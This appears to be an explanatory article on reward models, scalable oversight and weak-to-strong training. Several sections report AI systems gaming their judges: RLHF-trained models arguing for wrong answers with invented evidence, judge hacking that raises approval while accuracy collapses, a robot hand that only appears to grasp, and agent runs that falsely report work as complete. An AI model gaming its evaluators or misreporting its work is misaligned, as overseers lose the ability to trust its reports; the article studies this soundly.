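# Can AI systems keep getting useful guidance from pooled human judgement once they exceed human ability?

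## How do AI systems learn from pooled human judgement?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they can do from text that people have written and, afterwards, from people's opinions of the text that the models produce. No one person supplies much of either, and developers merge the contributions into a single training signal. "Pooled human judgement" means many people's answers, ratings, forecasts or stated values, combined in this way.

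Learning from pooled human judgement is easy to defend while the contributors know more about a task than the system does. Researchers disagree about what happens once the system is better at the task than the people correcting it. Much of this disagreement depends on how judgement gets from people into a system and what exactly the people were contributing.

### Imitation, comparison and explicit aggregates

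AI systems learn from pooled human judgement mainly through imitation. A developer trains a model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, and the model gets better at this by learning what the writers knew, how they argued and what they got wrong. A model that continues text well does not necessarily do what a user asks, so developers add a second, more deliberate round of imitation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The company hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good responses, then trained its existing model GPT-3 on them, using roughly 13,000 prompts.

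An AI system cannot learn a task by imitation if people cannot demonstrate it, as with moving a robot that has many joints and a non-human body. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore asked contractors only to compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors picked the better clip, usually within five seconds. A separate neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward while the system practised. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which the researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward by hand.

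The network that predicts people's choices is called a reward model. The whole procedure, which trains a system to produce outputs that people are likely to rate highly, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, which takes less work than judging each pair separately.

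To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores that the reward model gives to responses A and B. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and to about 88% if A scores two points higher. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, in that the difference between two players' ratings determines the predicted chance that one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to every response's score changes no prediction.

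Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the best fit scores A about one point above B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

The developer then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. There is usually a penalty for drifting far from the version trained by imitation, since a system can otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's errors. No person reads the responses at this stage. The reward model scores them by extrapolating from the sample that people judged earlier. OpenAI used 31,000 further prompts for this stage, with no human labels.

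*Constitutional AI* (2022), from the developer Anthropic, makes the same observation about RLHF and replaces most of the human labels for harmlessness with the verdicts of an AI model that applies written principles. This is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Humans then mainly contribute the principles. If members of the public draft them together, the text is a pooled statement of values.

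Such a text is an explicit aggregate, which people combine openly before any system learns from it. A median forecast is another example. Suppose five people put the chance of an election upset at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90%. The median is 30%, and it would still be 30% if the highest forecast were 99%. A developer can train a system on the median, give it to the system as information, or use it as a benchmark for the system to beat. Anyone can also check the five forecasts to see who disagreed, which is much harder with a reward model.

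### One reward model, many raters

People who rate responses often disagree. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which matches the Bradley-Terry figure above only by coincidence. Some disagreement is unavoidable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that raters who understand the task the same way and try to be consistent still disagree, because many comparisons have no unambiguous ground truth (a correct answer that can be known independently of the judge).

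Pooling mostly combines raters' choices on different pairs of responses, rather than their votes on the same pair. To save money, OpenAI gave most comparisons to just one contractor each. It then combined the choices into one dataset, without the raters' names, and trained a single reward model on it.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule in which an option's score is the average probability that raters prefer it to the alternatives. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

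Suppose 80% of users are well off and gain 1 point of benefit from seeing something else, while the other 20% gain 10 points from the Pell Grant information. Averaged over all users, the information is worth 2 points and the alternative 0.8. But a comparison records only which option a rater picked, not how much better it was for them. The alternative therefore wins 80% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry fit scores it about 1.4 points higher. The fit would be the same if all users mildly preferred the alternative but chose a little inconsistently, so nobody could tell from the comparisons whether the disagreement came from a split between two groups or from ordinary noise.

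Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have a reason to misreport their preferences to shift the result in their favour. They propose a reward model that predicts a spread of possible scores for each response instead of one number. They tested it on data that mixed two sets of instructions, one asking raters to favour helpful answers and the other asking them to favour refusing harmful requests. The spread showed where the two conflicted, but someone still has to decide how to settle the conflict.

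### Answers, checks and decisions

People guide AI systems in three ways. They supply answers, as when a doctor writes an example answer to a medical question. They check answers, as when a doctor marks a system's diagnosis right or wrong. They also decide what they want, as when a patient chooses between a longer life and a more comfortable one.

Once a system diagnoses more accurately than the doctor, each of these jobs is affected differently. Her own answers are now less accurate than the system's. Her checks remain useful only if she can recognise a wrong diagnosis that she could not have corrected herself. The choice still belongs to the patient, however well the system diagnoses, though bad information could lead her to choose badly.

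RLHF blurs the last two jobs by recording both as a single choice. A rater who prefers response A may have spotted a factual error in B or may simply like A's tone. While collecting training data, OpenAI told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user; for the final evaluation, it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. The same pair of responses could get opposite verdicts under the two instructions without anyone making a factual mistake, because OpenAI's researchers had changed what they wanted raters to favor.

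### When checking is easier than producing

Much of the hope for human guidance rests on checking, because checking an answer can be far easier than producing it. A child can check a completed sudoku that took a good solver an hour by confirming that the printed clues are still in place and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. This works because the rules completely define a correct grid and each check is simple. The backflip is somewhat similar because people recognise one when they see it.

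Some properties of computer code are much easier to check than others. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run. They can easily find out by running it. Checking whether it contains a subtle security hole is harder, and *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) describes reliable labels for this as extremely expensive.

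Judging a long research plan may be no easier than writing one. One step may depend on an experiment that nobody has run. The worst flaw may be something the plan leaves out, and a reader would often need to know about as much as the writer to notice it. Some evidence suggests that people misjudge plans in this way. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, reports that reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel but less feasible than researchers' own. When experts carried out the ideas, that advantage disappeared and reviewers preferred the finished human projects.

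An expert close to the subject may do better. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) had an author of a published paper rate 24 follow-up proposals from AI agents, and the author gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 for dwelling on minor details. These ratings are one person's opinion, and there were no results to test them against. The system's own account is also a poor substitute for a check. The review describes a study of complete scientific workflows in which 641 of 849 failed runs still ended with a message that the work was complete.

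### Better than whom?

"Exceeding human ability" can mean beating one person, the best available expert, or a pooled crowd. A system counts as superhuman only on tasks where it is more accurate than the best available people.

Whether a model appears to exceed human ability can depend on which people it is compared with. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave five people difficult exam questions to answer without help. Four of them averaged 57%, while the fifth scored 84%, above the model's best result. The model therefore did better than most of the five but worse than one. Headlines often omit this detail. International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026) gives a score of 36% for doctors with access to references. The gap is striking, but it doesn't show how a panel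 of the best specialists would have done.

A crowd's pooled judgement can be more accurate than its typical member's, because independent errors partly cancel, but less accurate than that of a few hand-picked experts. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, scores AI systems separately against its whole community and against selected Pro Forecasters. In February, it projected that AI would pass the community by April 2026 and the Pro Forecasters by mid-2027.

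By late 2026, AI systems had passed experts on a number of tasks with an automatic score. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* reported that the model beat expert-written programs on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, with one attempt at each. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents improved on the best published models on all 20 of its benchmarks, almost entirely through engineering tricks. But AI systems had not passed experts at explaining what they saw. In *EurekaBench* (2026), the best agent scored 29.8% at finding the mechanism behind a set of observations, against 63.7% for mechanisms that people had discovered. Its predictions were nearly as accurate as the human solutions' (47.4% against 48.8%), so a judge who checked only predictions would have missed most of the difference.

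### Scalable oversight

Researchers call the methods for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors scalable oversight. The term did not start out with that meaning.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the problem of scalable oversight with an office-cleaning robot. The designers want to reward the robot if the user would be happy with the office after inspecting it for a few hours. The user can make that judgement but can't spend hours on every training example, so the robot learns from quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible. It can do well on those by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper suggests letting the robot see the true reward on a small fraction of attempts, say 10%, and learn from these which quick signals to rely on. Because the problem comes from the user's limited time, it arises even when the robot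 cleans no better than the user.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) kept the 2016 paper's point about cost for ordinary systems but argued that for an artificial general intelligence the issue becomes safety, since people may be unable to tell whether it is acting in their interest or deceiving them. Bowman and colleagues then defined the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand", citing the 2016 paper for the idea.

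The older sense is still in use. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* deliberately returns to it, and *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, lists both problems, the cost of frequent evaluation and behaviour too complex to evaluate. The two problems need different remedies. A larger budget for raters helps when careful judgement is merely expensive, but more raters of the same kind may add little when none of those available can tell good work from bad. Supervisors then need a way to break the hard judgement into easier ones that people can still make reliably, which AISI describes as the idea behind scalable oversight methods.

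## Why might human judgement stop being a useful guide?

Suppose a system writes mathematical proofs that its raters can't follow. The raters still have to pick the better of two proofs, and the training procedure still counts whichever one they pick as better. The argument that human judgement fails at this point has three premises:

1. Training rewards what judges approve, whether or not it is correct.
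2. When work is beyond their own ability, judges make systematic errors, meaning that they lean the same way in similar cases.
3. Optimisation finds those errors, because answers that benefit from them earn more reward.

People draw two different conclusions about what happens when an AI system exceeds its judges' ability. The first is that the system can't learn anything its judges don't recognise as better. If raters can't tell a good proof from an excellent one, they reward both equally, so training doesn't push the system towards the excellent one. Some researchers similarly claim that human data limits how good a system can become through imitation. The second conclusion is that the system learns to give answers that look right to its judges, so its rewards rise while its answers do not improve, which is called judge hacking.

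If judges are out of their depth and guess at random, the system stops learning from them and reaches a ceiling. Exploitation requires more, because the judges must favour something that the system can produce more of. Suppose a judge approves 80% of correct proofs, 30% of clumsy wrong ones and 90% of polished wrong ones. A system that is right 60% of the time, and clumsy when it is wrong, wins approval 60% of the time. If it learns to polish its wrong proofs, approval rises to 84% with no change in accuracy, which is more than the 80% it would get if every proof were correct.

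Developers may notice a ceiling, since the ratings stop improving. Exploitation is harder to notice because it looks like progress.

### Do judges make the same mistakes?

The first premise is true of RLHF by design. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether people approve of it, and the reward used in training, which is usually a prediction of that approval. The reward can therefore be wrong because the reward model mispredicts the judges or because the judges are mistaken. Leaving out the reward model does not solve the problem, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same overoptimization in methods that train directly on people's comparisons of answers. The premise is false where an automatic check supplies the reward,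 as when AlphaGo Zero learned Go from wins and losses, so the argument only covers tasks without such a check.

The second premise is more open to dispute. AISI lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of systematic error in human ratings. People have these flaws before a system exceeds human ability, but the flaws matter more afterwards because a judge who can't work out the answer is less able to correct for them.

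Data from Wen and colleagues suggest that people make many of the same mistakes. Computer science and engineering students were asked whether programs were correct. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with actual correctness and 0.63 with one another. If the students had made their mistakes independently, their verdicts should have correlated with one another at only about 0.24 (0.49 times 0.49). They probably shared mistakes because they checked programs in the same way. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and whether a program passed the two simplest tests predicted their verdicts better than whether it was correct.

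AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), when one judge rejected a correct answer, most of the other judges rejected it too in 61–88% of cases, depending on the judge and the dataset, compared with 16–36% of cases when that judge accepted the answer.

### How much of a high score is real?

Even random errors make the best-scoring answers look better than they are, because some answers score highly through luck. The size of this selection effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow normal distributions with mean zero. The expected true quality of an answer with score s is then:

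E[quality | score = s] = s × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

The fraction of a high score that is real, on average, equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and error have equal variances, that fraction is half. If the error's standard deviation is three times that of quality, its variance is nine times as large and the fraction is a tenth, so an answer that scores 5 would have an expected quality of 0.5.

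Suppose a developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows the average result when true quality has a standard deviation of 1.

| Answers generated | Standard deviation of the error | Score of the chosen answer | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 12.2 | 1.2 |

When judgement is very noisy, the developer badly overestimates how good its chosen answer is, but searching harder still finds a better one. In this model, searching harder never makes true quality worse.

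Systematic errors in human judgement can make an AI system worse. Suppose each extra page of padding lowers an answer's true quality by 0.2 points, but raters are impressed by length and add a bonus of 0.5 points. The score reflects both effects, so it rises by 0.3 points per page even as quality falls. A system can learn to write longer answers because the bonus recurs every time, whereas a random error won't recur the next time it gives a similar answer. Adding more raters doesn't remove the bonus if they all share the same weakness.

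Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the same formula to diagnose errors in reward models. If independent error were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the score. In their experiments, true quality rose and then fell. They attribute this mainly to optimisation producing answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

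### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao and colleagues couldn't afford enough human labels to measure this, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as better, and trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

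They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the system's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-n sampling, the true gain followed this curve:

gain = d × (α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers fitted the curve to data for n up to 1,000 and used it to correctly predict the results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a slower decline.

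Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true scores. Making the optimised language model larger didn't make over-optimisation worse, which is somewhat reassuring because more capable systems might be expected to exploit reward models better. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, and they warn that their curves may not hold once systems can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

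Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. The gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence K or the logarithm of the number of comparisons M, whichever is smaller. Collecting more data therefore raises the limit very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%. To make use of each additional unit of K, a developer needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

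Both studies used a reward model as the ground truth, so neither tests what happens when people approve wrong answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap and mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen and colleagues tested the effect on people. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. Correct verdicts earned higher pay.

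The study compared models before and after RLHF. For the reading task, it used two reward models, a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbots and one trained on judgements of this task. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests. Human approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely improved in any of them.

| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
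|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF than on the earlier ones, so they don't seem to have been careless. On the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when their answers were wrong.

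Wen and colleagues' paper became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but its support for that claim is weaker than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages. When Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems in the setting with the general reward model and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. Wen and colleagues responded that the limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators also work with limited information.

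The criticism doesn't invalidate the measurements of people, which Chandna and colleagues did not repeat. Evaluators who had the passage in front of them approved more wrong answers after RLHF. But the training had rewarded arguments without any way to check them against the passage, a flaw that a competent developer would try to avoid. The rerun suggests that the argument depends heavily on its second premise, because the language model learned to answer correctly when the reward model had the information it needed.

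Chandna and colleagues also restored the faults while keeping the newer language model. Accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall, which looks more like a ceiling than exploitation. However, the language model was working from fragments, so the judge was not the only thing limiting it.

### What makes a judge easy to fool?

If exploitation of a judge depends on how far the system is ahead of it, every improvement in AI systems makes human judges less useful. If it depends mostly on the judge, better judges could stay useful for longer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by training two small language models against eight AI judges, in twelve combinations. The models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, solved school-level maths problems. The judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, saw each problem and solution without the correct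 answer, and the reward depended on how strongly they favoured "yes" when asked if the solution was right.

No combination gained more than four percentage points in average accuracy, yet the judges approved more answers in all eleven combinations where Wang recorded this. With one of the weaker judges, a 1-billion-parameter model, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while approval rose from 62% to nearly 100%. Wang also ran the same training with actual correctness as the reward. The larger model then improved by about five points, so the judge had caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller model made no clear gain even then, so the judges alone don't explain its failure to improve.

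A system can evidently start exploiting its judge's mistakes well before it surpasses the judge. Most of these judges were larger than the models they judged. One of the strongest accepted a solution that was correct until the last step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

Wang measured the share of a judge's initial resistance to wrong answers that it later lost. A judge that rejects 80% of wrong answers at first and 40% later has lost half its resistance. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to lose less (a rank correlation of −0.69). Larger judges also lost less than smaller ones in the same model family, but families differed widely. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the loss ranged from 37% to 85%.

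The evidence on speed also counts against the first explanation. The 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of the smaller model than the 7-billion-parameter judge was of the larger one, so under that explanation it should have lasted at least as long. It instead reached the halfway mark 3.5 times sooner, but Wang cautions that twelve combinations are too few to separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of its lead statistically.

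A bigger limitation is that the experiment hardly tests the case people worry about, in which the judge is less able than the system it judges. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did. Wang points to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where the judge was weaker than the system and weakening it further sped up the reward hacking. The experiment also used a single task, with two to four training runs per combination and judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first. People may be harder to fool than these judges, or may fail in different ways.

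Using several judges as a precaution didn't work in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026). The researchers trained a model against three AI judges at once, using the lowest of their three scores as the reward. The share of the model's wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%, while its accuracy didn't change. A fourth judge that wasn't used in training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%, so the model had evidently learned something that worked on judges in general.

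### Can AI systems already out-argue people?

People are harder to study in this way because training a system takes far more verdicts than an experiment can collect from them. Research on persuasion gives some idea of how easily a system could sway them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in experiments covering 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again.

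The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and the AI systems shifted them 4.6 points further. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours practising with the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. Their results improved by one point, which could easily be due to chance.

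The AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. An AI system held to human length and speed only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants seemed largely unable to tell false claims from accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

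This isn't judge hacking, because the researchers told the AI systems to persuade, and the participants gave opinions on policy instead of checking answers. But it bears on the third premise, because a system that can already sway people without being accurate has less to discover during training. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. That would be reassuring in politics, but it doesn't help much with training, where a rater's verdict goes into the data straight away. Limiting the length of answers might help more, but it would leave out explanations that a careful judge could use.

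### When would human judgement still work?

The most common reply to the argument is that judges don't need to match the system, because checking can stay easier than producing. For this to work, the mistakes that matter have to be visible to someone who couldn't have done the work, and the judge has to look for them. The wrong sum in Wang's experiment was visible in this way, but the judge still missed it. A change of procedure can make a large difference. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a judge that had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's answer accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers in a test on 128 problems. But this procedure depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, and people can't do that for problems beyond their ability.

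It is also possible that human errors are mostly random. The selection effect would then waste much of the optimisation without reducing true quality, and a system could learn the underlying pattern despite its judges' mistakes, which is one way students surpass their teachers. Aouad and colleagues' scaling law gives this some support, because it keeps the same form when the comparisons contain random errors, although the guaranteed gain depends on how noisy they are.

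The reply works only if judges' errors are independent of each other and unrelated to anything the system can control. The students' shared mistakes about programs and the overlapping errors of AI judges suggest that they often aren't. Errors other than raters' random mistakes also matter. The labels in Gao and colleagues' experiments contained no random mistakes, but optimisation could still find weaknesses in the smaller reward models.

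Finally, judges may improve along with the systems they judge, since they can use AI tools too. Wang's finding that better judges were less deeply fooled is encouraging, but the coached debaters' small improvement suggests that better tools do not automatically make better judges. To keep up, judges would have to reduce their false approvals faster than the system learns to produce new ones. They would also have to know when to trust the tools. AISI treats it as an open question whether raters tend to ignore AI assistance or follow it uncritically. If a rater always follows it, she adds no judgement of her own, and the system learns to satisfy the AI assistant.

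## Can a system surpass the people it learned from?

A system that learns by imitating people can do better than everyone it learned from, so a model trained to predict the moves of mediocre chess players is not bound to play mediocre chess. There are two reasons for this. The system can filter out mistakes that its teachers don't share, and it can use their answers as a hint about which of its own abilities to apply.

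### Filtering out mistakes

Suppose 40% of a model's teachers choose the right move in a chess position, while the other 60% split evenly among six wrong moves. A model that learns to choose moves in exactly these proportions is right 40% of the time. If it always picks the most common move instead, it is right every time. But if the 60% all choose the same wrong move, this strategy makes it wrong every time.

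Developers can move a model from one way of choosing to the other with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the model raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The table shows how often the model would find the right move in the two cases.

| Temperature | Wrong teachers scatter over six moves | Wrong teachers share one move |
|---|---|---|
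| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence* with human games from the chess website Lichess. They trained small language models to predict the written record of a game one character at a time, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models did not receive the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels, to establish its own rating.

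At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither surpassed its best teachers. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can't do so at that temperature if every teacher is equally likely to supply each answer. The model's expected score is then the average of its teachers' expected scores, which can't be higher than the best of them.

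Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time, up from 23%. The uneven gains fit the way weak players tend to lose, by playing reasonably until they blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move is usually not a blunder.

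The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but that the difference between 1500 and 2000 isn't just random mistakes. In positions that came up often, the moves in the 1500 dataset were indeed less varied than those in the other two. However, this comparison covers only three datasets, and the researchers could measure variety only in openings, early middlegames and endgames, since most other positions occur once.

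A rating of 1500 is also far below a strong human player's, so a model can surpass all its teachers without being superhuman. Zhang and colleagues stress that they have no evidence that filtering out errors leads to solutions a human expert couldn't find.

### When most of the teachers are wrong

A model can learn the right answer from a mostly misinformed crowd if the people who know it write about the subject more often than the rest. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. Suppose 100 people share a mistaken idea about a point of law and ten lawyers know better. If every lawyer writes about it once but only 5% of the others do, the training text contains ten correct statements and five mistaken ones, so the most common answer is right even though 91% of the people are wrong.

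Filtering and selection both work only if someone has supplied the right answer. Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model could answer questions that none of its teachers could. If one writer knows which company Anna works for and another knows where that company has its offices, a model that has learned from both can work out where Anna's employer is. This only helps when the answer follows from facts that people already know separately.

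To study these effects, Abreu and colleagues invented facts about fictional people and places and gave simulated experts a mixture of true and false beliefs about them. They then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on paragraphs expressing those beliefs. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. In a test of skill selection, the model could do well even when each expert knew no more than a tenth of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew.

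The result with 100 experts is close to the best case for filtering, because the researchers drew each expert's errors independently at random. Real people's mistakes overlap more, as with the computer science students who misjudged many of the same programs. Abreu and colleagues note, when introducing skill selection, that non-experts often share misconceptions.

### Teaching a stronger student

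People can give useful guidance to a model that is already better than they are at a task. Suppose a language model has learned from its training text to tell valid proofs from invalid ones. If someone asks it to sort proofs into two piles without giving a criterion, it could sort them by validity, length or elegance. Labels from a person who judges validity correctly 70% of the time can indicate that validity is the criterion, as long as it explains the labels better than length or elegance does. The model can then use its own ability to judge validity and outperform the person. Researchers call this elicitation, because the labels draw out an ability that the model already has.

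Most later work builds on an experiment by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know how well people could supervise superhuman models. Because such models didn't exist yet, they used small models in place of people. Training a more capable model on labels from a less capable supervisor is now called weak-to-strong training.

The OpenAI researchers first trained a small model on correct answers. They then used it to label new examples and trained a larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained a separate copy of the larger model on correct answers to measure how well it could perform. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the computing power used to train them varied by a factor of about ten million.

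Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5 of the gap. A value of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The measure does not reflect the size of the gap, since a student that scores 61% also gets 0.5 if the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 62%.

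Students nearly always outperformed their teachers, but how much they recovered varied a great deal by task.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | Over 0.2 even with very weak teachers; often over 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers; up to about 0.4 when the teacher was closer to the student | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
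| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | About 0.1; almost never over 0.2 | Training the student on the conversations first, without the preference labels |

The preference task had the worst results and is the closest to how developers train chatbots, because RLHF trains a reward model to do the same task. First training the model on the conversations raised the fraction of the gap recovered by 0.1 to 0.2, but most of the gap remained. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They didn't know why the results on the language tasks were so much better.

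The largest improvement on the language tasks came from an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The term worked mainly by making students copy fewer of their teachers' mistakes. It helped less when teacher and student were close in ability, and sometimes made results worse.

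Without the extra term, students learned some of their teachers' mistakes along with the task. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall before it had seen all of the training data once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 0.05 more of the gap on this task and 0.15 more on the language tasks, but the researchers could identify the peak only because they had the correct answers.

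### Why would disagreeing with the teacher help?

Burns and colleagues' students improved most when they disagreed most with their teachers. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain conditions, this has to be so:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

All three quantities are averages of squared differences. The errors measure how far the student and the teacher are from the truth, and the misfit measures how far the trained student is from the teacher's labels.

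Suppose, for example, that house prices rise in a straight line with size, and that the student can only learn straight-line relationships. The teacher overvalues every house by £20,000 and also makes a £10,000 error that is equally likely to be up or down, whatever the size of the house. In thousands of pounds, the teacher's average squared error is 20² + 10² = 500. A straight line fitted to many of these valuations averages out the £10,000 errors but keeps the overvaluation, so the student's squared error is 20² = 400. The misfit between student and teacher is 10² = 100, which equals the student's gain.

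The student therefore keeps only the errors it can reproduce. If it were flexible enough to copy all of the teacher's valuations, the misfit and the gain would both be zero.

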